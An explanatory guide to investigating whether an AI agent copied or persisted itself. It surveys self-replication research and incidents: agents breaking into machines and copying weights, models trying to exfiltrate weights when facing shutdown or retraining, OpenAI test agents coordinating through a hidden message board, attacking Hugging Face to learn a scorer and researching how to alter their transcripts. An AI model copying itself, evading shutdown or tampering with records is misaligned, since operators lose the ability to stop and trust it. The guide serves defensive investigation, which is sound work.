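# How to investigate claims that an AI agent copied or persisted itself

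## What would count as an AI agent copying itself?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, writing files and sending messages. In the full sense, an agent copies itself when it sets up a second working agent that does not need the first, though most investigations begin with something much smaller. AI developers and safety researchers treat the ability to make a full copy as a warning sign, because an operator would have to find and stop every copy instead of a single agent in one place.

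Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its own server. On Monday an engineer finds a 240-gigabyte folder of model files on a second machine, and nobody remembers putting it there. The agent's record of Friday's work includes the sentence "I have backed myself up." Someone stops the agent, and ten minutes later a process with the same name is running again. Each of these could be a sign of copying, but each also has more ordinary explanations. To choose between them, the engineer first has to decide what "itself" refers to and how much of it would have to exist elsewhere to count as a copy.

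### The parts of an agent and where they sit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, divides an agent into the model and the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). An investigator needs a finer division because the parts are located in different places.

The model weights are the files of numbers, often tens or hundreds of gigabytes, that hold what a model has learned. They do nothing until a program called an inference server, usually running on graphics processors (GPUs), loads them into memory and uses them to answer requests. The harness is the program around the model that sends it prompts, runs the commands it outputs and stores its memory. The prompt is the text that gives the model its role and task. Memory files carry notes from one session to the next. Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent log in to other machines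 or use paid services.

Where these parts are located depends on who runs the model. Some operators run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Others rent access through a provider's API, a network address where the harness sends text and receives the model's reply.

| Part | Model on the operator's machines | Model behind a provider's API |
|---|---|---|
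| Weights | Operator's disk or shared storage, with a loaded copy in GPU memory | Provider's servers only |
| Inference server | Operator's machine, often a different one from where the agent runs commands | Provider's servers only |
| Harness | Operator's machine | Operator's machine |
| Prompt and memory files | Operator's disk | Operator's disk; the harness sends the relevant text with each request |
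| Credentials | Configuration files or a password store | The same, including the key that opens the provider's API |

The parts also differ enormously in size. The essay *Personality self-replicators* puts the text files that define an agent built on OpenClaw at around 50 kilobytes. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw as an open-source harness that connects a model to lasting memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. The weights of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, take up more than a terabyte, about twenty million times the size of those text files. An agent can send the text files in one email, but copying a terabyte of weights takes time, uses a lot of disk space and tends to be visible in graphs of network traffic.

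An agent that uses a model through an API normally has no access to the model's weights. Its commands run on the operator's machine, which doesn't hold the weights and receives only the model's output from the provider. To copy the model, the agent would have to gain access to the provider's systems.

Agents that work inside an AI company are the exception, since they may already have some access to its systems. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a setting built to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of the interview. But running the model in-house doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach its weights. If the inference server is on another machine and the agent's account cannot read the weights folder, the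 agent has about as little access to its weights as an API customer.

An instance is one running occurrence of an agent, and many instances can share the same weights. Persistence, which doesn't require copying, means that an agent, its notes or its processes continue after a session ends or after somebody stops the agent.

### The records an investigator can use

A transcript is the harness's record of a session: messages, the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A tool call is the model's request for the harness to act, such as by running a command or writing a file. Transcripts are often the first thing people search. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million of them for cases in which its model Claude had reached the real internet during tests. But a transcript covers only what passed through the harness, and a script the agent started in the background may keep running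 long after the transcript ends.

System logs come from the operating system, the cloud platform or the network equipment, so they do not depend on the harness. Some record egress, which is data leaving a machine or network. Process lineage is the record of which program started which, and it can link an unexplained process to the agent or to an ordinary restart service.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Matching hashes show that two sets of weights are the same, even if the files have different names. A mismatch doesn't prove that the models are different, because converting weights to another format changes the hash but leaves recognisably the same model.

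### Six states that people call "copying itself"

The phrase covers at least six different situations. They run here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. *The agent only says that it copied itself.* For this to be the whole story, the model must have produced the statement, and no new file, process or connection may correspond to it. Models do assert things that never happened. Among the test incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were models that invented missing data without admitting it, as Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reported. A matching file or process would refute the reading that there was only talk. If a person or another program wrote the sentence, there was not even a claim by the agent.

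2. *It left notes for a later run.* The agent must have written text in a place from which a later instance loads it. OpenAI's disclosures include a clear case. Partway through a coding task, a model had to summarise its progress so that it could carry on, and it put into the summary an instruction describing itself as free of an assistant's obligations. It then resumed work and never mentioned the instruction, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour. So the text persisted, with no visible effect. The finding fails if the harness wrote the file as a matter of routine, or if no later instance ever read it.

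3. *A second instance runs on the same system.* Two instances must be active at the same time, and process lineage or a tool call must lead from the first to the second. No new weights are needed, since both can send requests to one inference server. If the supposed second instance began only after the first had ended, it was a restart. If the extra process is a helper that the harness uses to run commands, there is still one agent.

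4. *The harness, prompt and credentials sit on another host and still call the provider.* Here the small parts have moved and the large one has stayed where it was. The files must be on the other machine, the harness must have run there, and the provider's records must show requests arriving from that machine with a working key. Files that nobody ever started do not meet the description, nor does a key that the provider had already cancelled. The agent in this state can do as much as it could at home, but it depends on an account that the provider can close.

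5. *A weights file was copied.* A complete set of weights must exist in a new place, and its hashes should match the original's. Developers often split weights into dozens of files, and a set with one missing will not load. An incomplete transfer refutes the finding. So does the discovery that the "second" folder is another route to the same files on shared storage. Even a perfect match leaves open who made the copy, and copied weights that no program has loaded cannot answer anybody.

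6. *A replica is answering requests.* A replica is a second working agent with its own copy of the weights, able to answer without the original. An inference server must have loaded the copied weights, a harness must be using it, and the pair must go on answering after someone disconnects the original. The finding fails if the new machine merely forwards requests to the old one, or if the server there has loaded some other model. A bare inference server with no harness falls short too, since it can reply to a question but cannot run a command.

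An agent need not reach these states in order. An agent behind an API can go from notes to a harness on another host, but it will ordinarily get no further. A self-hosted agent might copy its weights without starting a second instance. In the Monday morning example, the sentence in the transcript supports only the first state. The returning process may be a second instance or a plain restart. The folder may contain a copied weights file, but someone would need to compute the hashes to check. Nothing found so far points to a replica.

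### How published definitions draw the line

Researchers who test for self-replication mostly use the term only for the last state, but their scoring rules vary, which affects how an incident compares with a published result.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires "a running, separated copy of itself, which has the same functionality" on a device the system can access. "Running" means that the copy is a live service that handles incoming instructions, so plain copy-and-paste does not count. "Separated" means that the copy survives the death of the original. The "same functionality" is required because the paper's concern is a copy that can copy itself again, which an ordinary model installed from the internet could not do. The system must also work out and carry out the plan without human help.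 This condition concerns how a copy came about, so investigators do better to settle it separately from whether the copy exists.

Their test had four milestones: gaining access to the target device, transferring the code and weights, starting the model as a service, and starting the agent program that uses it. A trial succeeded when both the model and the agent program were running on the target and responding. The targets were Docker containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers but share the same hardware. "Separated" therefore meant that the copy ran as independent software, and switching off the physical server would presumably have ended both the original and the copy.

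The same condition led Pan and colleagues to work mainly with open-weight models. If an agent that relies on a provider's API copies its harness to another host, the copy also relies on the provider, and both stop when the provider shuts the model down. The copied harness is therefore not a replica under Pan and colleagues' definition. The operator still has an unauthorised agent to deal with, which is a good reason to give this state its own name.

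The February 2026 version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) uses a definition that is, if anything, stricter. It requires the agent to make a complete, working replica by moving its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines or clusters without human supervision. The report's scoring is looser than its definition. In the test, an agent manages a service on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines, while an automated process keeps reducing the number of running containers. Milestone 3, labelled "replication", counts any new instance, including one the agent adds by raising the number of instances in its existing service. Only milestone 4 requires a new, separate deployment.

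One Mistral model reached the replication milestone in every run but never achieved the separate deployment. To reach the replication milestone, it asked a cluster manager for more containers of a kind already running, which is closest to a second instance on the same system. Someone who read only the replication column would wrongly conclude that this model reliably copies itself. Even the separate deployment can fall short of the written definition. Claude and GPT-4o models were among those that achieved it, but Anthropic and OpenAI hold their weights, so what the agents deployed did not include the model.

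Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which separately tests an agent's ability to obtain resources, get hold of model weights, replicate onto new computers and persist there. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which published the suite, caution that passing every component task does not guarantee that an agent can complete the whole sequence. One task, Recursive Replication, also checks whether a deployed copy can do the same task itself. Pan and colleagues were worried about this ability, which goes beyond a copy answering requests. An incident report can record a replica without showing that the replica could make another.

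### When "itself" is the difficult word

All of these definitions assume that the thing on the second machine is recognisably the thing on the first. Sometimes it isn't.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Palisade, defines copying as the transfer of prompts, weights and harness, and counts a success when the replica answers inference requests. The agents that ran on Qwen, an open-weight model, could transfer their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not, so the researchers put Qwen's weights on the starting machine and had those agents install Qwen on the target. In an Anthropic experiment of October 2026, GLM-5.2 likewise spread a model other than itself. It ran on a separate server and spread Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, across a network of emulated Android devices, according to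 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

Neither Claude nor GLM-5.2 copied itself in these runs, because the new machine held a different model with different abilities, which fails the "same functionality" condition. The runs do show that an agent can install a working model on a machine it has broken into, which is most of the work of replication. The distinction may hardly matter for containment on the first day, since the operator must stop an unauthorised model either way. It does affect what to expect next. If the small model cannot repeat the process, further spread depends on the large one, and cutting off the large one stops it. In the Anthropic experiment, no other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

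It is safer for a report to name each part of the agent that moved and to use "replica" only when the weights are the same. Two agents with the same notes and different weights may behave quite differently, and an investigator can check the weights' hashes far more easily than an agent's personality. One could object that an agent's identity doesn't lie in its weights. *Personality self-replicators* treats OpenClaw agents as defined by their text files, and on that view an agent has in some sense moved if its prompt and memory now run on another company's model. The objection has some force where the harm comes from the agent's goals and credentials rather than from its particular model.

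By that rule, it doesn't matter how the weights reached the new machine. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights, unprompted, from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. If a Qwen agent downloads Qwen this way and starts it with a copy of its own harness and prompt, the result is the same working agent as if it had sent the files from its first machine. The network trace is different, with a large download at the target but no large outbound transfer from the original host.

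Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a stranger case, from experiments with a self-hosted system. One instance of an open-weight model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both loaded from the same stored weights. The application was supposed to translate plain English into an invented query language called kelp, but at the start it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means of deployment.

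The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem. It fine-tuned the model, training it further on new examples, and replaced the old version with the result. The application and every future instance of the coding agent then ran on the new weights. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

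This is not self-replication under Pan and colleagues' conditions, because the agent did not set up a separate copy and the model it left behind was deliberately different from the one it started with. It can still cause the alarm in the Monday morning example, since fine-tuning commonly writes its results as new files and an engineer may find two large sets of weights. Their hashes will differ, but the engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the second set has nothing to do with the agent.

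Of the six states, this is closest to notes left for a later run, except that the agent wrote them into the weights. In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model, and a search of the memory files would not have found either one.

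## What have AI agents been shown to do?

Researchers have shown repeatedly that an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself when it is told to and can access its weights. There is much less evidence that agents do this unasked, and most of it comes from staged tests. Air and colleagues call the first capability and the second propensity, and an investigator needs to consider both before reading the logs. If an agent had no access to its weights, a claim that it copied them is implausible, however capable the model is. If it had access and was instructed to keep a service running whatever happened, the claim should be taken seriously.

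### Copying on request

Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could copy itself to a second machine that it was allowed to use. They ran 32 language models in the same general-purpose harness, which gave each model a command line and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. They told the agent to make a replica of itself but not how to do it. The agent had to log in to the second machine, which had only basic software, then notice what was missing and install it. They ran ten trials of each system.

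Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters. Each model had only ten trials, so those rates represent one success and seven successes, and the trend is more informative than either figure.

Every model in the study came out in January 2025 or earlier, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so an investigator can reasonably assume that a current open-weight model of moderate size can copy itself to a machine it can already log in to. Some of the agents also took steps nobody had asked for, such as killing processes that got in their way and scanning the system for useful information. These steps might look hostile in a log, but the agents took them while carrying out an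 instruction.

In 2025, Black and colleagues ran five frontier models through RepliBench and found no credible threat of self-replication at that time, although the models passed many of the component tasks. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' result, because they supplied the machine and the weights that an agent has to obtain itself in RepliBench. A coding agent on a company's own GPU servers may be closer to the conditions of Pan and colleagues' easier test.

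### Breaking in first

In the Palisade experiments of May 2026, Air and colleagues did not give the agent access to the target machine. Each run began with two containers on a GPU server, one holding the agent and a set of weights and the other a small web application with one deliberate weakness. The agent had explicit instructions to break into the second container and copy the weights. In most of the open-weight runs, it also had instructions to start a second agent to do the copying, and not to stop until it had.

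The researchers tracked eight milestones: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in, gaining full control, locating the weights, copying them, starting an inference server and getting an answer from it. Only the last counted as success, and the copy didn't have to show that it could repeat the process.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Weights reached the target | A model answered there |
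|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 (33%) |

Since the Claude and GPT agents were installing Qwen's weights, the 81% for Opus 4.6 isn't a rate of self-copying.

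The middle columns are probably the most useful to an investigator. Weights reached the target in 186 of these runs, but a model answered there in only 78. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together copied the weights 42 times and never got an answer. A complete weights folder on a second machine is therefore fairly weak evidence that a copy ever ran, even if an agent certainly put it there. The gap is smaller for the best recent model, Opus 4.6, which got an answer in 29 of the 35 runs in which it had moved the weights.

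The percentages also leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4 declined 46 of 82. But the refusals were inconsistent, and describing the same task differently could make them disappear, so an investigator shouldn't treat a model's general reluctance as proof that it didn't copy itself. When an agent complied but failed after handing over to the second agent, it was usually because it ran out of room in its context window or the transfer timed out.

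Palisade also tested whether an agent could copy itself along a chain of machines. The team gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new agent. That agent did the same to a machine in Finland, and the agent there did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last replica could still continue. They had given each machine the address of the next target. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate. In the separate container tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 9% of second hops and 6% of third hops succeeded, again excluding refusals.

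People can also build the copying into the software. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (malware that spreads from machine to machine) that works out its attack for each new target. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it runs open-weight models on the GPUs of machines it has already taken over. Import AI reported that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and replicated after 88% of the successful exploits, or roughly 37% for the whole sequence. The researchers had written helper tools for the replication step, so the 88% mostly reflects a model's ability to use a prepared procedure. If an investigator finds a worm like this, the first explanation to consider is that a person built it.

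### Spreading a smaller model

Most news readers will have in mind Anthropic's study of October 2026, and its parts are easy to confuse. In the network experiment described earlier, GLM-5.2 had eight emulated devices on which to install Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5.2 itself was too large for any of them. The researchers had left a maintenance port open on each device, with no password. Tom's Hardware reported that the sequence reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

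A separate experiment tested whether small models could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine hardware types. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, Gemma would need an estimated 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on one new host, according to Tom's Hardware. No model that fitted on the cheap devices completed the whole cycle on its own.

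When the nine-billion-parameter model passed notes in a text file from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study. The later runs had the same weights as the earlier ones and did better because of the notes. An agent's notes are therefore worth recovering even when no weights have moved, since they may explain how a later instance did something that an earlier one couldn't.

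News coverage left out some of these details. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, described the experiments as a test of whether models could find devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. That fairly describes the threat Anthropic was studying, but the complete sequence installed a different and far smaller model. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) did report that the experiments had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres, and it gave Anthropic's forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. Anthropic extrapolated that date from a general index of AI capability, and a more capable model would still run very slowly on a TV box.

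### What the critics dispute

Most critics accept that these experiments worked but doubt that the results would carry over to a real network. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts responding to the Palisade paper said that modern models are so large that copying one would mean moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored company network. One of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to feasibly replicate itself. Watkins was more worried about human attackers than about rogue systems roaming the internet.

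Palisade's own list of limitations supports much of this. The targets had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers, and each stored its login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agent knew which machine to attack. Targets also needed suitable GPUs and, for the largest Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes of free disk space. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside tests.

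The traffic objection is weaker inside an organisation that works with AI. Engineers there move large models between machines every day and routinely set up new inference servers, so a transfer that would stand out at a law firm may not stand out there. The agents in the Palisade runs also varied how they transferred and configured each copy, and a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. In the Monday morning example, the operator's agent already runs beside the company's own GPUs, so the practical barriers are lower than in the general case the critics describe.

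Tom's Hardware criticized Anthropic's study, arguing that setting up a model on a new device could take days, while ordinary malware can do its work in seconds, and that the network traffic would make the activity easy to detect. It acknowledged that agents could make malware better at coping with unfamiliar machines, perhaps in a hybrid that uses a model only when the ordinary code cannot proceed. Such a hybrid could spread without storing model weights on most of the machines it infects.

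### When nobody asked for a copy

The experiments described so far measured what agents can do when told to copy themselves. Evidence about what they do without being told is harder to interpret, because researchers have to give the agent a reason to copy itself and then decide what counts as copying.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than half of the 21 models tested showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The agents managed a service on Kubernetes, and each model had ten trials in each of two settings. In the first setting, requests surged and the agent had to restore the service to a healthy state. The prompt did not mention copying. The researchers counted adding instances, the standard remedy for an overloaded service, as replication.

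The trials distinguished reasonable scaling from excess. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added instances in every trial. Qwen added 66 in all, each time more than the task needed, while Claude added 20 and never exceeded what the task needed. The difference matters to an operator paying for the instances, but it is little evidence of whether either model would move itself to another machine. The proprietary models ran behind outside APIs, so their weights were not on the cluster.

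Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a threat would make a model break a rule. When the prompt forbade o4-mini to consume cluster resources, it added instances in 20% of trials, down from 90%. When the prompt also warned that failure would lead to its shutdown, the share rose to 30%. They describe this as survival pressure bringing the risk back, but with ten trials the increase is only one run. The number of runs with too many instances did also rise, from zero to two. According to the text, the Claude models stopped replicating under the rule, but the accompanying table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding instances in every trial.

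The second setting is the test described earlier, in which an automated process keeps removing the agent's instances. The prompt comes close to requesting a copy, because it makes keeping the service continuously available the agent's primary mission and tells it to take appropriate measures if the number of instances falls. But only seven of the 21 model configurations in Liu and colleagues' version created a separate deployment in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs. In one run, it created a working deployment, saw that the old one was still shrinking and created another under a different name. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recognise that the task was finished. An engineer who saw this on a live cluster could easily think that the agent was spreading under different names to avoid being recognised.

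The strongest experimental evidence of an agent copying itself without being asked comes from Pan and colleagues. In one scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. The researchers reported runs in which it then replicated itself, without any instruction to do so, to continue pursuing its long-term goal. The agents used open-weight models and had real access to their own weights, but the researchers had planted the shutdown cue and supplied the means to replicate. A separate shutdown test in the same paper explicitly told the agent to avoid termination, so its results shouldn't count as spontaneous.

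A better-known study, *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, showed less. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published it in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they were about to be replaced. Their real weights were on their developers' servers, which could not be reached from the test environment. The "weights" they tried to copy were a stand-in file that the researchers had put in the test environment. The attempts revealed something about what the models would try in that situation, but the copied file could not have run as a model.

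Press accounts dropped the distinction. An article that SoylentNews reposted in February 2025 described the o1 and Claude Opus tests as an earlier instance of AI "being able to clone itself". It did note, however, that the models in the Apollo tests were pursuing an assigned mission, and that those in an early version of Pan and colleagues' study had copied themselves because they were told to. Anyone who cites the 2024 tests as proof that a commercial model escaped is relying on press accounts rather than the test results.

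Training can make attempts far more common. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This opportunity was also staged, but the size of the gap suggests that an investigator should find out what the agent had recently read or learned about its own future, as well as which model it was.

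Agents have also written programs that copy themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents shared a virtual machine. Each was told to convert a system from Python into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. When they noticed conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours, and they disabled accounts and stopped processes that the other models were using, all without being asked. The malware contained no model. A process that keeps returning after an engineer stops it could be a similar program, and a search for copied weights would not find it.

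### What has happened outside replication experiments

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests of other abilities. In Anthropic's case, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

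The OpenAI incident was much larger. On July 8 the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat they discovered that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared software repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this message board by July 13, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. They also researched how to alter their own transcripts. Agents that started later found the board and continued the work posted there. The board's founder called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a new agent with the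 same task took a name that also began with PHASEONE. The founder gave it a dossier of research in progress, and the new agent, which METR describes as the founder's designated successor, went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

OpenAI's experiment launched both PHASEONE10841 and its successor. Of the six states set out earlier, this is notes left for a later run, on a very large scale. Someone who saw only the message board might well conclude that PHASEONE10841 had copied itself, because the successor had nearly the same name, the same task and its predecessor's accumulated knowledge. The successor picked its name partly to distinguish itself from the founder. The names also confused METR's investigators, who at first took PHASEONE for a phase of one of the agents' projects and learned only on a third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent.

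Agents can keep a project going across many runs, hand over leadership and recruit others without moving any model weights. The incident makes claims that a project persisted this way more plausible than they would have been a year earlier. An operator who stops one instance may find another continuing its work, even though only text has been copied.

None of the main findings METR lists about the attack concerns an agent moving its own weights. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability had risen from 5% to 60% since 2023. That finding predates the models involved in the July incident and covers only the situations the institute chose to test.

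## Which ordinary processes look like an agent copying itself?

Computers that run AI agents copy files and restart programs all day for reasons that have nothing to do with the agents. Backup software duplicates folders, training jobs save new model files every few hours, and the operating system restarts programs after they crash. An engineer who is already worried that an agent has copied itself can mistake any of these for the agent's work.

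The table lists the likeliest candidates. The last column gives the check that best separates each one from copying by an agent.

| Process | What it does | What the operator sees | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or snapshot | Saves files or a whole disk at set times | A second set of model or agent files, perhaps on another machine | Find a run in the backup program's history that covers those files |
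| Training checkpoint | Saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash doesn't lose the work | Several model-sized folders whose hashes all differ | Find the training job that lists the folder as its output, and who started it |
| Download cache | Keeps downloaded models for reuse | One huge file under two names | See whether both names lead to the same data on disk |
| Service manager | Restarts a program that has stopped | A process that returns with a new process ID | See whether the service manager is the new process's parent |
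| Autoscaling | Adds instances when demand rises | More agents or inference servers than before | See which account requested the extra instances |
| Subagent | Handles part of a task for the main agent | A second session that no user opened | Look for the parent session in the new session's record |
| Scheduled task | Runs a command or the agent at set times | Activity at 3 a.m. with nobody at the keyboard | Look for an earlier request that the task would satisfy |
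| File synchronisation | Keeps a folder the same on several machines | The agent's notes on another computer, or a "conflicted copy" beside the original | Find the transfer in the synchronisation program's history |
| Log forwarding | Sends log entries to a central store, and resends them if it gets no reply | One action that appears twice, or appears after the agent stopped | Compare the event's ID and original time, ignoring the arrival time |
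| Mixed time zones | Some systems log local time and others UTC | An action hours before or after it could have happened | Convert every time to UTC |
| Partial sleep | Wakes a sleeping computer briefly with its screen off | A reply from a machine that should be off | Look up that second in the power log |

These checks don't rule out an agent's responsibility if the agent set up the process itself. In Irregular's experiments, for example, the coding agent started the training, so it would have been responsible for any checkpoint from that job, even though the training software would have written the file.

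### Extra model files

Checkpoints are hard to recognise from the files alone, because their hashes match neither the original model nor one another. They may be much larger than the model, because they often include the working data that the training software needs to resume. A series of folders with rising step numbers and fairly even gaps between save times is typical of a training run, although copying a file can change its timestamps.

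In a download cache, two file names can have matching hashes because both lead to the same file. The standard software for downloading from Hugging Face, for example, usually stores each file under a name derived from its contents and puts a link with a readable name in another folder. Both names open the same 240 gigabytes, so counting them separately gives 480. In the Monday morning example, the folder was on a second machine, so a link could explain it only if the two machines share storage.

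Backups tend to contain a lot besides the model, so if the second machine also holds that week's spreadsheets and source code, a backup job probably copied the whole disk. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment, usually without duplicating unchanged data, so a snapshot of a 240-gigabyte folder may take up almost no extra space.

Closing a Mac laptop can create a large file that includes parts of a running agent. According to *PMSET(1)*, the manual page for the Mac's power-management command, Mac laptops by default copy their memory to disk when they sleep. The Mac uses this file only to restore itself after losing power.

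### Copies of the agent's text files

The open-source harness OpenClaw routinely copies its own files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action and compared the images. They found numbered backups of the configuration file, which lists the agents, their models and their messaging channels. Each backup includes the time of its last change, so an investigator can match the copies to known edits and updates.

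According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the software also keeps configuration changes that it rejected and up to 32 broken versions that its repair tool replaced. An operator could find more than thirty nearly identical files for one agent in the same folder, even though OpenClaw is using only one of them.

Copies on other machines are more alarming, but they can also be part of the design. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends backing up the agent's persona, instructions and memory to a private online repository. *Personality self-replicators* defines replication of such an agent as copying these text files somewhere else and starting the copy, so the recommended backup already completes the first step. The copy's contents can help distinguish a backup from replication. OpenClaw tells users to leave the configuration, credentials and session records out of the repository,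 but a copied agent would need a configuration and a working key to run. Finding those in the remote copy is a reason to look further, though a user may have uploaded them by mistake.

Some platforms make remote copies automatically. Replit, a service for building software with an agent, sends the agent's changes to a backup called "gitsafe-backup". An engineer who lists the places a project sends its code will find that name, even though nobody on the team set up the backup.

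Old software can also make a machine appear to have two agents. Earlier versions of OpenClaw may have left behind a second workspace folder, though only one workspace is active at a time. An older version of the program can also remain after an update, which OpenClaw's troubleshooting guide calls a "split brain" install. Each configuration backup records the version that last changed it, which helps identify which installation made which changes.

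Missing files can be as misleading as extra ones. A new OpenClaw agent starts with a file called BOOTSTRAP.md, which guides a first conversation where the user chooses the agent's name and personality. Gruber and Hilgert found that the agent deletes this file after setup. The deletion stops setup from running twice, according to OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping*, but someone who saw it in a transcript might think the agent was hiding where its instructions came from. With the standard file, setup counts as complete once the persona, identity or user file differs from its template, or once a memory folder exists. If none of that has happened and BOOTSTRAP.md is gone, normal setup doesn't explain the deletion.

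OpenClaw clears other records on a schedule. Gruber and Hilgert found that it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours and does this early in startup, so a restart during an incident can remove older logs before investigators read them. Entries in the list of subagent runs may disappear after about an hour under the default settings. When a user deletes a session, however, OpenClaw keeps the transcript's text and only renames the file, adding "deleted" and the time.

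### Processes that come back

In the Monday morning example, a process returned ten minutes after someone stopped it. OpenClaw's main process, the gateway, passes messages between chat services and agents and runs the agents' tool calls. On a Mac, it normally runs under launchd, the system's service manager. OpenClaw's *Gateway lifecycle on macOS* explains that launchd starts the gateway when the user logs in and restarts it after a crash. The new process has a new ID, but its process lineage will show that launchd started it.

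A delayed restart can be confusing. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process*, launchd may stop restarting the gateway after a burst of crashes, sometimes for about an hour, until someone logs in or opens the control page. An engineer who logs in to confirm that the agent is off may therefore restart it. The gateway's log can help show whether it crashed, because only a clean shutdown leaves a line about the signal that caused it.

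OpenClaw also has two background services that can interfere with each other. If both are active on one Mac, the gateway may restart every few seconds, so process lists taken ten seconds apart show different process IDs. The changing IDs can make it look as if the agent is evading attempts to stop it. When this conflict is the cause, launchd's list will show both services loaded.

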